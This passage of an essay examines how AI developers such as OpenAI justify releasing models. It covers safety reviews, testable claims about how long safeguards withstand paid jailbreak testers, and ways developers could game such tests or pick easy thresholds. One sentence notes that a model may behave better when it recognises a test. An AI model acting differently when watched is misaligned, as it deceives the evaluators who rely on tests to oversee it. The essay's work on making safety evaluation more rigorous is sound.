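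By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before releasing it. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. But this process doesn't specify what result would lead to a decision against release. Stelling and colleagues noted that the framework gives only "potential" ways to assess safeguards, and suggested that OpenAI say what evidence would be enough.

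A number doesn't help much if only the developer can check it. By December OpenAI was proposing that companies prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capabilities. It wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so others can't verify them, and its chief scientist acknowledged that such values are hard to compare between companies.

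The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that carrying them out in full would be far better than current practice. That seems fair, since doing so would produce records and alerts that a testable claim needs, but not the claim itself.

### Objections to fixing a claim in advance

A developer that knows how others will judge it can prepare for the test and neglect everything else. If it saw the twelve questions, for example, it could train its classifiers to block exactly those. Keeping the questions sealed prevents the crudest gaming. Clymer and colleagues suggest other precautions. Their imaginary developer pays testers large sums for success, doesn't let them own shares in the company, and learns from their prompts only through the routine process it uses to patch any jailbreak. A developer might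 still protect the tested subject and neglect others, so the outside specialists could draw a new subject from a longer list for each round. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so it is worth tracking how often it recognises one. These precautions won't prevent all gaming, but a vague claim would remove the need for gaming only by making the test impossible to fail.

Tests also can't reproduce a rare catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and no number of testers with twelve questions can establish such a limit. The objection is correct, and the rewritten claim avoids it only because it predicts who will get answers, not whether anyone will build a weapon. If the testers succeed, the developer has lost an important reason for thinking a catastrophe unlikely. Even if they fail, the developer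 still has to argue that the answers matter and that attackers have no easier path. The uplift model makes that argument explicit but doesn't turn it into a measurement.

Publishing a claim may help attackers. Most of the terms in the table reveal very little, but the questions, the successful prompts and the details of the monitor are more dangerous to publish. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer disclose that it has withheld evidence, explain the evidence's role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Readers then at least know which steps they are taking on trust. The testers should know as much about the safeguards as attackers will, so a developer that plans to describe a classifier publicly after release should describe it to the testers first.

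Finally, a developer may choose a threshold that it knows it will meet. It could run the test privately, see that nobody succeeds within 10 hours, and then announce that its safeguards will withstand 10 hours of attack. The prediction could still fail, but the developer has already seen that it probably won't. Publishing all earlier tests would reveal this. Even without them, readers can see that 10 hours is a low threshold and ask why a rival promises 150, whereas they can't compare two companies that both say "very difficult".

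It would be better if someone other than the developer chose the threshold. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, which could specify the attacker, the budget and the pass mark for all three. But the founders are all developers, so they would still be setting their own limits.
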